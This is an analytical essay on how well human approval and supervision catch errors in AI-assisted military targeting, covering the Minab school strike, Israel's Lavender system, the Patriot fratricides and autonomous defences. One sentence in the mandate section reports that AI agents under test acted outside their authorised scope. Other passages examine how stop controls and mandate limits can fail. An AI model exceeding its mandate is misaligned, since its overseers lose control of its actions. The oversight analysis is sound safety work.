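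The causes are less certain, because almost all the information about them comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished investigation. The officials broadly agree on the early events. The school building had once been part of a base belonging to the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and by 2018 a commercial satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the main database of potential targets, still listed the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there used that data to set the coordinates.

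Several people could have caught the mistake. In 2019 an analyst logged changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main database. When the DIA's data is old, officers are supposed to check it against recent imagery, and apparently nobody did. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites an earlier report that targeting staff used a picture about seven years old that did not show the school. This is a bit puzzling, since commercial images from 2018 already showed the pitch. The picture was either older than that or not detailed enough to show a playground.

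Staff cuts had also removed a check that had become routine, though it was not mandatory. The Pentagon started a civilian-harm programme in 2022 that mapped where civilians were before an attack, and the Trump administration ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed Minab. Officials could not say whether a review would have raised the alarm. A review would probably have helped, because a recent picture would have shown a playground, but only if the reviewers had time to look at this site among a thousand.

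### Whether AI had a part in it

No published evidence shows that AI chose the school by itself or put the wrong label on it. The label was years old. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error looked like an ordinary human mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

By September the account had become less favourable to the software. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that planners had entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and that it then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

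These accounts are compatible, because a person can cause the original error and the software can still make it easier for everyone else to miss. Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and people had spent some of those hours looking at targets. If the staff believed that the software was now doing part of that work, nobody was doing that part.

CNN's reporting complicates this explanation. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who say that senior commanders bypassed warnings in key databases that the intelligence was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. So some officials blame people for expecting the software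 to warn them, while others say that commanders ignored warnings that existed. Perhaps the alerts appeared in one program and never carried over to Maven, or the junior staff and the commanders made different mistakes. Better software would help if the alerts never reached Maven, but it can't do much about a commander who has read the warning and wants to go ahead.

Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that an automatic check was possible, though it doesn't prove that Maven was defective in February.

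The United States has made almost the same mistake without any AI. In 1999 the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency and passed the target to the military. Planners assumed the CIA had verified it, and the strike killed three people. Since then, the main change has been the number of targets. If one target file in 2,000 has a fatal error that nobody catches, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every three weeks, and one that strikes 1,000 a day will do so every two days.

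In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and the town of Lamerd, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. This was the most severe public conclusion, but "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the war, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

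The Pentagon's own report could settle some of these disputes. Its investigator submitted a version in April, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials meant to withhold it until after the elections, and it appears not to have been released by early December. Cohen's sources say that, at least up to early July, Central Command had not ordered the last of the three standard stages of damage assessment. The first two establish whether a missile hit and damaged its target. In the third, which is the most likely to show that the target was the wrong one, analysts review all the available intelligence. A US official, however, told CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace that stage.

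### Lavender and the Gospel

Reports on Israel's systems in Gaza bear more directly on the question of speed, because they give the time for a single decision rather than an average. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures to strike. Most of the detailed claims about these systems come from six unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to +972 and Local Call.

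They alleged that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army knew from manually checking a sample that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong. Several said they spent about twenty seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denies this account. It calls Lavender a database and says it is not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. In a statement that The Cove quotes, the military says the systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions.

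Both accounts could be accurate, since the military is describing its directives and the officers were describing what they say people did in practice. Records of when each recommendation appeared on a screen and when somebody approved it would do much to settle the matter, but Israel has not published any. Until it does, the figures of twenty seconds and 10 per cent remain allegations from six people, who may have worked in the same few units.

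If the figures were right, they would be damning, since ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people wrongly marked. A check that only confirms the target is a man would hardly reduce that number, because it would catch none of the cases in which the software mistook a male teacher or police officer for a militant.

Slower reviews also appear to have been feasible, despite the number of names. Spending twenty seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. Spending twenty minutes on each takes about 12,300 hours, which fifty analysts could finish in six weeks of normal working days. An army at war would have to take those analysts from other jobs, and a target who is about to move may be gone before an analyst reviews the name. Still, a state with enough money for the bombs could probably also pay for the additional analysts.

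The Cove argues that the dispute over figures hardly matters for other armies. Whether the review took 20 seconds or 200, a force that uses AI to produce targets on a large scale needs a written procedure for how a person exercises authority over them. That is right about procedure, but the figures do matter for judging what happened in Gaza, because an officer can learn quite a lot more in 200 seconds than in 20.

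### What the law asks of the person who approves

The main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, but both accept that many of these rules bind every state as customary law. The rules make no exception for targets that software proposed.

Distinction means the approver may direct an attack only at fighters and military objects. If it is unclear whether a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school, is in military use, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is not. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. A program can estimate the number of deaths, but it can't determine how many are excessive for this launcher on this day, because that is a value judgment.

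The duty that AI affects most is the duty to take precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. *Iran* (2026), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, treats the outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure of this duty.

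What is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, and a commander under fire can do less than one with a week to prepare. Lack of time is a weak excuse for Minab, because the United States and Israel chose the day the war began and the building had been in the database for years. Checking a commercial satellite image takes minutes. If planners could not do this for all of the thousand targets, they could have begun with fewer.

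A commander's legal responsibility depends on the information reasonably available at the time, so approving a strike based on wrong machine output is not automatically a crime. An honest and reasonable mistake isn't a war crime, and carelessness alone usually isn't either. The UN mission's statement that the failure at Minab "went beyond negligence" therefore matters. The reported warnings matter too, because a commander who bypassed an alert about stale intelligence can't easily claim to have had no reason for doubt.

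Several parties can be responsible at once. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use. Individuals are responsible for crimes they commit with the required knowledge or intent, and superiors may be responsible for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine also holds commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. Suppliers are the hardest to hold responsible. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data. American law also gives military contractors a broad defence when they build equipment to approved specifications.

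The danger is that blame is divided among so many people that nobody bears enough of it to be punished. At Minab, an analyst logged a change in the wrong system, an agency kept an old label, a planner trusted what was on the screen, and a commander was in a hurry. Naming one accountable officer for each strike, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, would help, provided the officer also gets the time and information to refuse.

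The Cove suggests some quick checks before a strike. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and the commander would repeat each item aloud. This would have required someone to say how old the picture of Minab was. A second officer would also have to agree when the expected civilian harm passes a set level. If each reading took thirty seconds, 2,000 targets would take about 17 hours in total, or 50 minutes for each of twenty teams over four days.

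Targeting experts who spoke to Bloomberg also hope software could compare each target with public maps and flag anything that looks wrong. Such a check ought to find a school that operates openly. But The Cove's version of a warning flag only adds paperwork and a later review, and does not stop the strike. If CNN's sources are right that commanders under pressure bypassed the warnings they already had, a flag about stale intelligence should block the strike until a named officer has looked at a recent picture and signed for it.

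## How well human approval catches machine errors

An officer who must approve a target prevents a wrong strike only if she notices that the target is wrong. Armed forces could measure how often their officers notice such errors, and a short formula shows how much that rate affects the number of wrong strikes.

### The arithmetic of approval

If a system nominates *N* targets, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the approver catches a share *d* of the wrong ones, then the approver lets through *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*) wrong targets.

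A list of 2,000 targets with an error rate of 5 per cent contains 100 wrong targets. An approver who catches half of them lets 50 through, and one who catches 90 per cent lets 10 through. These figures are invented because armed forces sometimes announce how many targets they have struck but almost never publish the error rate or the share of errors that approvers catch.

Adding a reviewer seems the obvious remedy, but the benefit depends on what that reviewer sees:

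| Who reviews the 100 wrong targets | Wrong targets that pass |
|---|---|
| A lieutenant who catches 50 per cent | 50 |
| The lieutenant, then a major who works separately from different evidence and also catches 50 per cent | 25 |
| The lieutenant, then a major who sees the lieutenant's signature and catches 20 per cent of what is left | 40 |
| The lieutenant and the major, working separately from one file in which 40 of the errors don't show | about 42 |

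A major who sees a lieutenant's signature on a file will tend to assume that somebody has already checked it. The lieutenant may also be less careful, knowing that a major will look at the file later. Hiding the signature solves that problem, but two careful people will still miss the same error if every document in the file repeats the same old database entry. The error about the school at Minab was of this kind for anyone who had only the target file.

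By this arithmetic, the stage-by-stage reviews that Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose would catch far fewer errors than you would expect from their number, unless later reviewers have new information.

A high *d* isn't enough by itself, because an approver could reach 100 per cent by refusing everything. An approver who catches 90 of the 100 wrong targets by refusing whatever looks doubtful might also refuse 10 per cent of the 1,900 correct ones. That would leave 190 military targets unattacked, and some may be launchers that fire the next day.

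### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as a label that identifies a lorry as a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. People at Central Command reportedly believed that Maven would flag outdated intelligence, a belief that could have led to errors of omission.

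The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. A commander who has twice seen the software mistake a lorry for a launcher may then ignore a correct alert.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Michael Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who was in charge of the 2023 directive.) Participants used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds per picture. After most answers they received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied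 whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of cases. Random advice contradicts about half of all answers, so participants may have switched in close to half of the cases where the advice contradicted them.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with a 25 per cent chance, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. These differences are modest, and the experiment did not assign anyone's background, so other traits could explain them.

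Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Following advice is sensible for someone who can't do the task. But scores this low also mean that many participants could not have checked the recommendation, however alert they were.

Military participants were less likely to adopt the AI's wrong answers. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough detail to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had a predicted 8.3 per cent chance of switching to its answer (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4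 to 12.1), against 18.2 per cent for the comparison group (15.0 to 21.3).

Putting these figures into the formula would understate how many wrong targets people would let through, at 8 of 100 for cadets and 18 for the public. It would leave out people who made the same mistake as the software before seeing its advice, and so let the error through without switching. Such people were probably common, since the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right and the public 52 per cent.

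The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it, because it is based on about as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice in total. Kahn and colleagues warn that they can't separate distrust of the system from people's confidence in their own first answers.

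It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI, were better at the task, and took the test three years after the public did. The difference remained after adjustments for AI background, practice scores, age and sex, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. Training may well be the reason, though the study can't prove it. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it becomes dangerous if a supplier has exaggerated the testing.

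A real approver would also see errors much less often than these participants, whose advice was wrong half the time. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. So the share of errors that approvers catch (*d*) may fall as the error rate (*e*) falls. If a better model cuts the error rate from 5 to 1 per cent, but approvers then catch only 50 per cent of errors instead of 90, the number of wrong targets that pass stays at 10 in every 2,000.

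Nobody in either experiment was tired, under fire or afraid of letting a real missile through. Neither experiment used a language model, which can give fluent written reasons for a wrong answer, and those reasons don't necessarily help the reader catch the error. Research that Kahn and colleagues summarise suggests that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that prompting people to check the advice independently works better.

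### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The crews of American Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had all three problems. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described it as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. A course presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describes a crew in which a tactical control officer identifies the object and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile. In practice, the computer labeled each radar track, and the officer had to decide whether to believe the label.

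On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radars, so one would have been heading for the battery's crew. The Tornado did not respond to the battery's electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically. The Patriot crew fired and killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

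The inquiry did not put the blame on one person. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the Royal Air Force's board had found several contributory factors, including the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* explains how they combined:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet.
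- The crew had about one minute to decide.
- Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats rather than on false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.

The officer had the authority to refuse, and a minute was long enough to wait briefly. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew lacked good independent evidence. Their only separate check was an electronic challenge, which both an enemy missile and a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would fail to answer. When the Tornado didn't reply, that seemed to confirm the computer's mistaken classification.

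On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the launchers were on standby, partly to prevent another accident, when a false track of a ballistic missile appeared. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. People understood this as preparation, but the system was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready was enough to fire, and the order in effect approved the launch.

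Friendly aircraft accounted for 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the campaign. There were few engagements, but two such accidents in eleven days were too many to dismiss as bad luck. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) also describes an American jet that mistakenly fired on a Patriot radar.

In 2004 the Army's chief of air defence, Michael Vane, asked researchers to examine what he called "unwarranted trust in automation" and a lack of vigilance among crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the Army's effort to improve vigilance, traces the Patriot accidents to both human and machine failures in his 2017 report *Patriot Wars*. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the Army neither fully corrected the software nor trained crews to expect the fault, so the people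 who approved the shots didn't know about it.

### When the approver mainly absorbs the blame

An approver who catches few errors can still absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the organisations that built and bought the system. In a 2019 article, the researcher Madeleine Elish suggested that the person nearest the controls can become a "moral crumple zone" in this way. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

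The 2023 article *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists nine roles that a person may play in an automated decision. One is correcting errors, and others include slowing the process down, preserving a job and giving a court somebody to hold liable. A person in any of these roles can satisfy a rule that requires a human in the loop.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, applies these arguments to the Pentagon. His main example is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore in August 2017. Ten sailors died. The Navy's investigation blamed the crew for complacency and poor knowledge of their systems, and prosecutors charged the captain with homicide, though he later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that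 the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Steering control had moved to another station on the bridge, and the crew became confused about who had it. Nobody who developed or installed the system is known to have faced any consequences.

A targeting officer could end up in the same position if the screen shows a confidence score of 0.91 but not the date of the satellite picture. An investigation that looks only at who pressed "approve" will identify the officer but overlook the missing date.

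An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues that approvers who redo the software's work lose the time it saved, but are hardly a safeguard if they don't. The article compares them with the "digital escorts" whom Microsoft hired to enter changes to government cloud systems on behalf of engineers in China. Many escorts lacked the skill to understand the changes.

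The dilemma does not always apply, because checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Software might search ten thousand images to find one building, but a person needs only one recent picture to see that it has a playground. The dilemma does apply when a recommendation depends on more material than anyone can read, such as months of telephone records that supposedly identify a militant.

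DiNapoli proposes asking whether people can understand and shape what the system does, rather than whether a person is in the loop. People can do this when they design and test the system, use it, and oversee its results, and he argues that less involvement at one stage requires more at the others. This approach would at least bring designers into an inquiry after a wrong strike. But it would also let an armed force claim that thorough testing makes up for an approver who barely looks, and testing can seldom prove that errors are rare enough. DiNapoli acknowledges that the International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that control during development can make up for little or no control when a weapon selects its targets.

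The usual reply is that people also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected that identification. The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending towards them. Either way, trusting the system more would probably have saved lives. If software makes fewer mistakes than people do, it could reduce total harm even when the person approving its decisions contributes nothing.

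The objection and the reply could both be right, because the objection concerns the approver and the reply concerns the software. One experiment could test both. Researchers would give old target files, whose correct answers are now known, to four groups under realistic time limits: people alone, software alone, software with an approver, and software with an approver who also has independent evidence. They would count the wrong targets each group accepted and the real ones it missed. If adding an approver who has only the usual file doesn't reduce the software's errors, that approver is there mainly to take the blame. If people alone make more errors than the software alone, the reply is right about the error rate.

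Even then, the total harm would also depend on how many targets a force strikes. A force that strikes 100 targets with a 10 per cent error rate hits 10 wrong ones. If software cuts the rate to 4 per cent but lets the force strike 500, it hits 20 wrong ones. The comparison therefore has to include the number of strikes with and without the software. No armed force appears to have published such a comparison. The early Maven test on tanks compared software alone with people alone, so it gives no value for *d*.

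### Repairs to the checkpoint

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that a human's final yes or no comes too late, because the software has already ranked targets and positioned forces. They propose SYNTHComm, which would put the commander's intent into the software in advance as constraints and weights. They describe the system's behaviour as a spectrum, with lasting elements such as the mission at low frequencies and quick reactions at high ones. A weighting function determines how strongly each affects what the system does. The mathematics is closer to a metaphor than a design, because the article reports no tests and doesn't explain how to measure the frequency of a decision.

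The simpler underlying idea is sound. Before a search begins, a commander could exclude every building whose latest picture is more than a year old. This rule would reduce *e*, and it would probably have kept the school at Minab off the list until somebody found a newer picture. A rule against striking schools would not have helped, because the database listed the building as military and a constraint can't correct a false record.

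Independent evidence is the best way to catch that kind of error. The approver could identify the object from raw video before seeing the software's label, as participants in the experiments did with their pictures, and then explain any disagreement. For the Patriot crew, a working link to a headquarters with a wider radar picture might have been enough. But some targets have only one source of evidence. An approver who can't check such a target should record this, so that whoever accepts the risk knows the target was not independently checked.

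A minimum review time would prevent twenty-second approvals, but it wouldn't ensure that reviewers use the extra time well. Reviewing 2,000 targets for ten minutes each would take 333 hours, or about 17 hours for each of twenty teams. That is feasible for buildings that planners selected months ago. A minimum makes no sense for an incoming missile, because an air-defense battery that waits for the review period to end may lose its radar and crew.

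An armed force could measure *d* directly by seeding an approver's queue with old files that contain known mistakes, with a block that prevents any approval of them from becoming an order. Airport security services already test screeners in a similar way, inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. If an approver catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, *d* is about 80 per cent, with a plausible range of 67 to 89. Regular seeding also keeps errors from becoming so rare that people stop looking for them. However, approvers may learn to recognise the seeded files, and a failure of the block could kill people, so it is safer to start in exercises than in a war.

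Refusal rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If an approver catches a share *d* of errors and refuses a share *r* of correct targets, the overall refusal rate is *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *r*, where *e* is the error rate. With an error rate of 5 per cent, an approver who catches 90 per cent of errors and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of correct targets will refuse 6.4 per cent of the list. An approver who refuses targets at random could have the same refusal rate and catch almost none of the errors. A rate near zero is more informative. If tests show that 5 per cent of nominations are wrong and an officer has approved all 2,000, the officer has caught none of the errors. The refusal rate would lose its value as a measure if managers turned it into a quota.

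Training probably raises *d*, but the effect depends on what is taught. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction to AI could even increase reliance on it, because people with a moderate background switched most. Patriot crews needed practice with false alarms. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer that the Army later developed to give less experienced crew members complex cases. Completing training is poor evidence that it worked, though. An Army test unit training on a later version of Patriot's software completed the scheduled events without meeting the performance objectives. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that people who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to assess a case themselves. Regular exercises with the software switched off would show whether that is happening.

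A limit on cases per approver would stop a force from using all the time software saves to add targets. At ten minutes each, one person can review 48 targets in an eight-hour shift without a break. A list of 2,000 targets would take 42 shifts, or about eleven approvers a day for four days, which is few compared with the number of people who arm and fly the aircraft. Commanders could evade the limit by letting one approval cover a whole base, so the limit would have to count each building separately.

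## Supervising systems that act without approval for each step

Extra approvers can give a force more time to check each building on a target list, but they won't help a ship's crew under missile attack. A missile that flies at 900 metres a second and appears on radar 20 kilometres away arrives in about 22 seconds. If it flies just above the waves, the crew can't detect it much sooner, because the curve of the earth hides it.

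The crew doesn't get all 22 seconds either. Suppose the ship's interceptor averages 600 metres a second and has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres out. It needs 8.3 seconds to fly that far, and the missile reaches that point 16.7 seconds after detection, so the interceptor has to leave within 8.4 seconds of the first radar contact. The software uses some of that time to confirm that the contact is real. If four missiles arrive together, the officer has about two seconds for each. (The interceptor is invented, but a faster one would add only a few seconds.)

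### Guns that fire by themselves

Navies dealt with this problem decades ago by letting software fire. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles, was made for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times", according to the Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025). In automatic control, an older version of the gun ranked the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and fired at about 3,600 metres, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. The 900-metre-a-second missile would cover that distance in six seconds and would then be four seconds from the ship. A sailor would have only those six seconds to notice a mistake and stop the gun.

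More than 20 allied navies use Phalanx, and a land version protects bases against rockets and mortar rounds, according to *CIWS Phalanx Tests*. National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy's Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun* reports that Phalanx shot down a Houthi missile in the Red Sea that had come within a mile of an American destroyer.

A person still decides when to put the gun in automatic mode, and can wrongly leave it off or turn it on. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx worked, but the crew had not activated it, according to Military Machine. In 1991 the frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in an automatic mode when the nearby battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips meant to confuse missiles. The gun fired at the chaff and hit the battleship.

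A United Nations report that called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons named Phalanx as a system needing more scrutiny, according to Defense Daily's *Navy’s Phalanx Cited In U.N. Report Critical Of Autonomous Targeting*. Scrutiny is fair, but guns like this are probably the easiest autonomous weapons to justify. They fire at fast objects heading for the ship, usually over open water, and the crew can switch them off when the threat has passed. Directive 3000.09 exempts many such weapons from its senior review for much the same reasons. The case for autonomous defenses is weaker on land, where friendly aircraft may share the sky with missiles. Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

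### Swarms, jammed drones and computer networks

Swarms can leave operators short of time even when each target moves slowly. If 40 drones find possible targets within the same five minutes, one operator has 7.5 seconds for each. Adding operators helps, but one of the main reasons to buy a swarm is to need fewer operators. The Pentagon's Swarm Forge project aims to develop new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems. One possibility, Breaking Defense suggests, is software that would direct defences against missiles and drone swarms at superhuman speed.

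Jamming creates a different problem, because an operator who can't reach a drone can't approve anything it does. CSIS writes that most drones fall or drift off course when electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts the radio link to their operator. The operator can sometimes still make the decision to attack, by picking out a vehicle while the link works and letting the drone fly the last few kilometres by itself. This fails if the vehicle drives into a wood and another comes out, or if jamming starts before anyone has seen a target.

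CSIS is inconsistent about whether any army has fielded fully autonomous systems. It writes that nobody has fielded a drone that handles everything from navigation to attack by itself, though Russia's V2U has come closest. Later in the same paper, it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement seems safer, because the only functions CSIS describes Ukraine using routinely are narrower ones, such as recognising targets and helping with navigation.

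In cyber defence, an agent might find a break-in and disconnect the infected computers within a second. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the tracker projects less than a minute by 2028. This is a good reason to repair flaws faster, but a defender who has a day can still spend fifteen minutes approving a patch. Approval is too slow only if the projection comes true or an intruder is already spreading through the network.

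A mistake is also easier to undo here, since an administrator can reconnect a laptop. It is harder to undo the effects of disconnecting a server that handles ammunition deliveries during a battle. An attacker who understands the defence could fake signs of infection on that server so that the defender's own software disconnects it.

### A mandate in place of approval

When nobody can approve each action, a commander can approve a set of actions in advance. For the munition circling over the valley, she might fix four limits:

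| Limit | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The valley, but nothing within 500 metres of the village | Jamming of satellite navigation puts the munition's calculated position a kilometre out |
| Duration | One hour | Refugees reach the valley after forty minutes |
| Target type | Launchers of one model | The software mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher, or attacks a launcher whose crew is surrendering |
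| Number of attacks | Two | Both attacks hit lorries |

The limit on the number of attacks gives the firmest guarantee, because it caps the damage even if everything else goes wrong. But if ten drones in a swarm share a limit of two attacks and jamming cuts them off from each other, each may still have both attacks available, and the swarm could make twenty. A commander who wants a firm limit has to assign attacks to particular drones before launch, and then loses the attacks assigned to any drone that crashes or finds no target.

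A commander who approves a narrow mandate is still judging something fairly specific. Approving "launchers in this valley until nine o'clock" is close to choosing a target, while approving "enemy vehicles in the province this week" leaves nearly all the choosing to software. Both could count as human judgment under a standard as loose as "appropriate".

Instructing a model to stay within its mandate is not enough. In 2026, AI agents under test acted outside their authorised scope on real computer systems. Engineers should therefore enforce the mandate's limits with separate controls that the agent can't change. For the munition, a simple circuit could disable the warhead when the hour is up. For a cyber agent, the network could reject its password on every machine outside the mandate. A separate control for target type is harder to build, because checking target type depends on the same kind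 of image recognition that may be wrong.

### Monitoring, stopping and losing contact

Under human-on-the-loop supervision, a person watches what the system does within its mandate. A supervisor can do this well for one slow machine but not for many fast ones. If she watches 40 drones and looks at each for five seconds, she sees each one only once every 200 seconds. Software can draw her attention to unusual behaviour, but it will probably miss errors it can't recognise, such as a drone mistaking a lorry for a launcher, and that drone will look normal on her screen.

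The number of attacks that still go ahead after a fault appears is roughly the time needed to stop the system divided by the time between attacks. If a swarm attacks every 10 seconds and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice the fault, 10 to decide and 5 for the command to arrive, the swarm makes about four more attacks. For the ship's gun, the sailor's six seconds include all three steps.

A stop control can fail even when the supervisor acts quickly. Jamming may block the command, or the munition may already be in its final dive. An enemy could forge a stop command unless the system checks where it came from, and that check can fail too. Stopping may also be more dangerous than continuing. A sailor who switches off a gun because one radar track looks wrong also loses its protection against any missile following that track. NSPM-11 requires systems to be controllable but sets no time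 limit, so a swarm that takes a minute to stop could comply.

Designers also have to choose what a system does when it loses contact. A drone can return, land, circle, destroy itself or carry on with its mandate. If drones are set to return, an enemy who knows this can use a jammer to send every drone home. If they are set to carry on, jamming won't turn them back, but their supervisor can't stop them if something changes, such as a ceasefire being declared. A reasonable compromise is to let a drone finish attacking a target that a person has already chosen, but not attack a new target. A cyber agent that stops halfway could leave a network partly repaired and partly disconnected, so the safer default may be to restore the last working settings.

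### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The US military is preparing for more of this supervision. In April 2026 it approved a revised doctrine for joint targeting, the procedures the armed forces use to decide what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the unclassified but unpublished text and reported on it in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

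The Pentagon told Bloomberg that it "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This statement can be consistent with the chapter, because the statement is about the present and the chapter is about the future. The statement doesn't specify which decisions are critical. It is also hard to reconcile with the Phalanx gun, which selects and attacks targets in automatic mode, unless the Pentagon doesn't count the gun's older software as AI.

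"Initiates actions" is just as vague, since the action could be moving a surveillance drone or launching a missile. The doctrine doesn't replace the review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, and it warns against relying too much on AI output "without human oversight". It also states that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't supply any. The update to the directive could have supplied them, but no new version has become public. Officers therefore have the 2023 rule and an unpublished expectation that practice will move beyond it.

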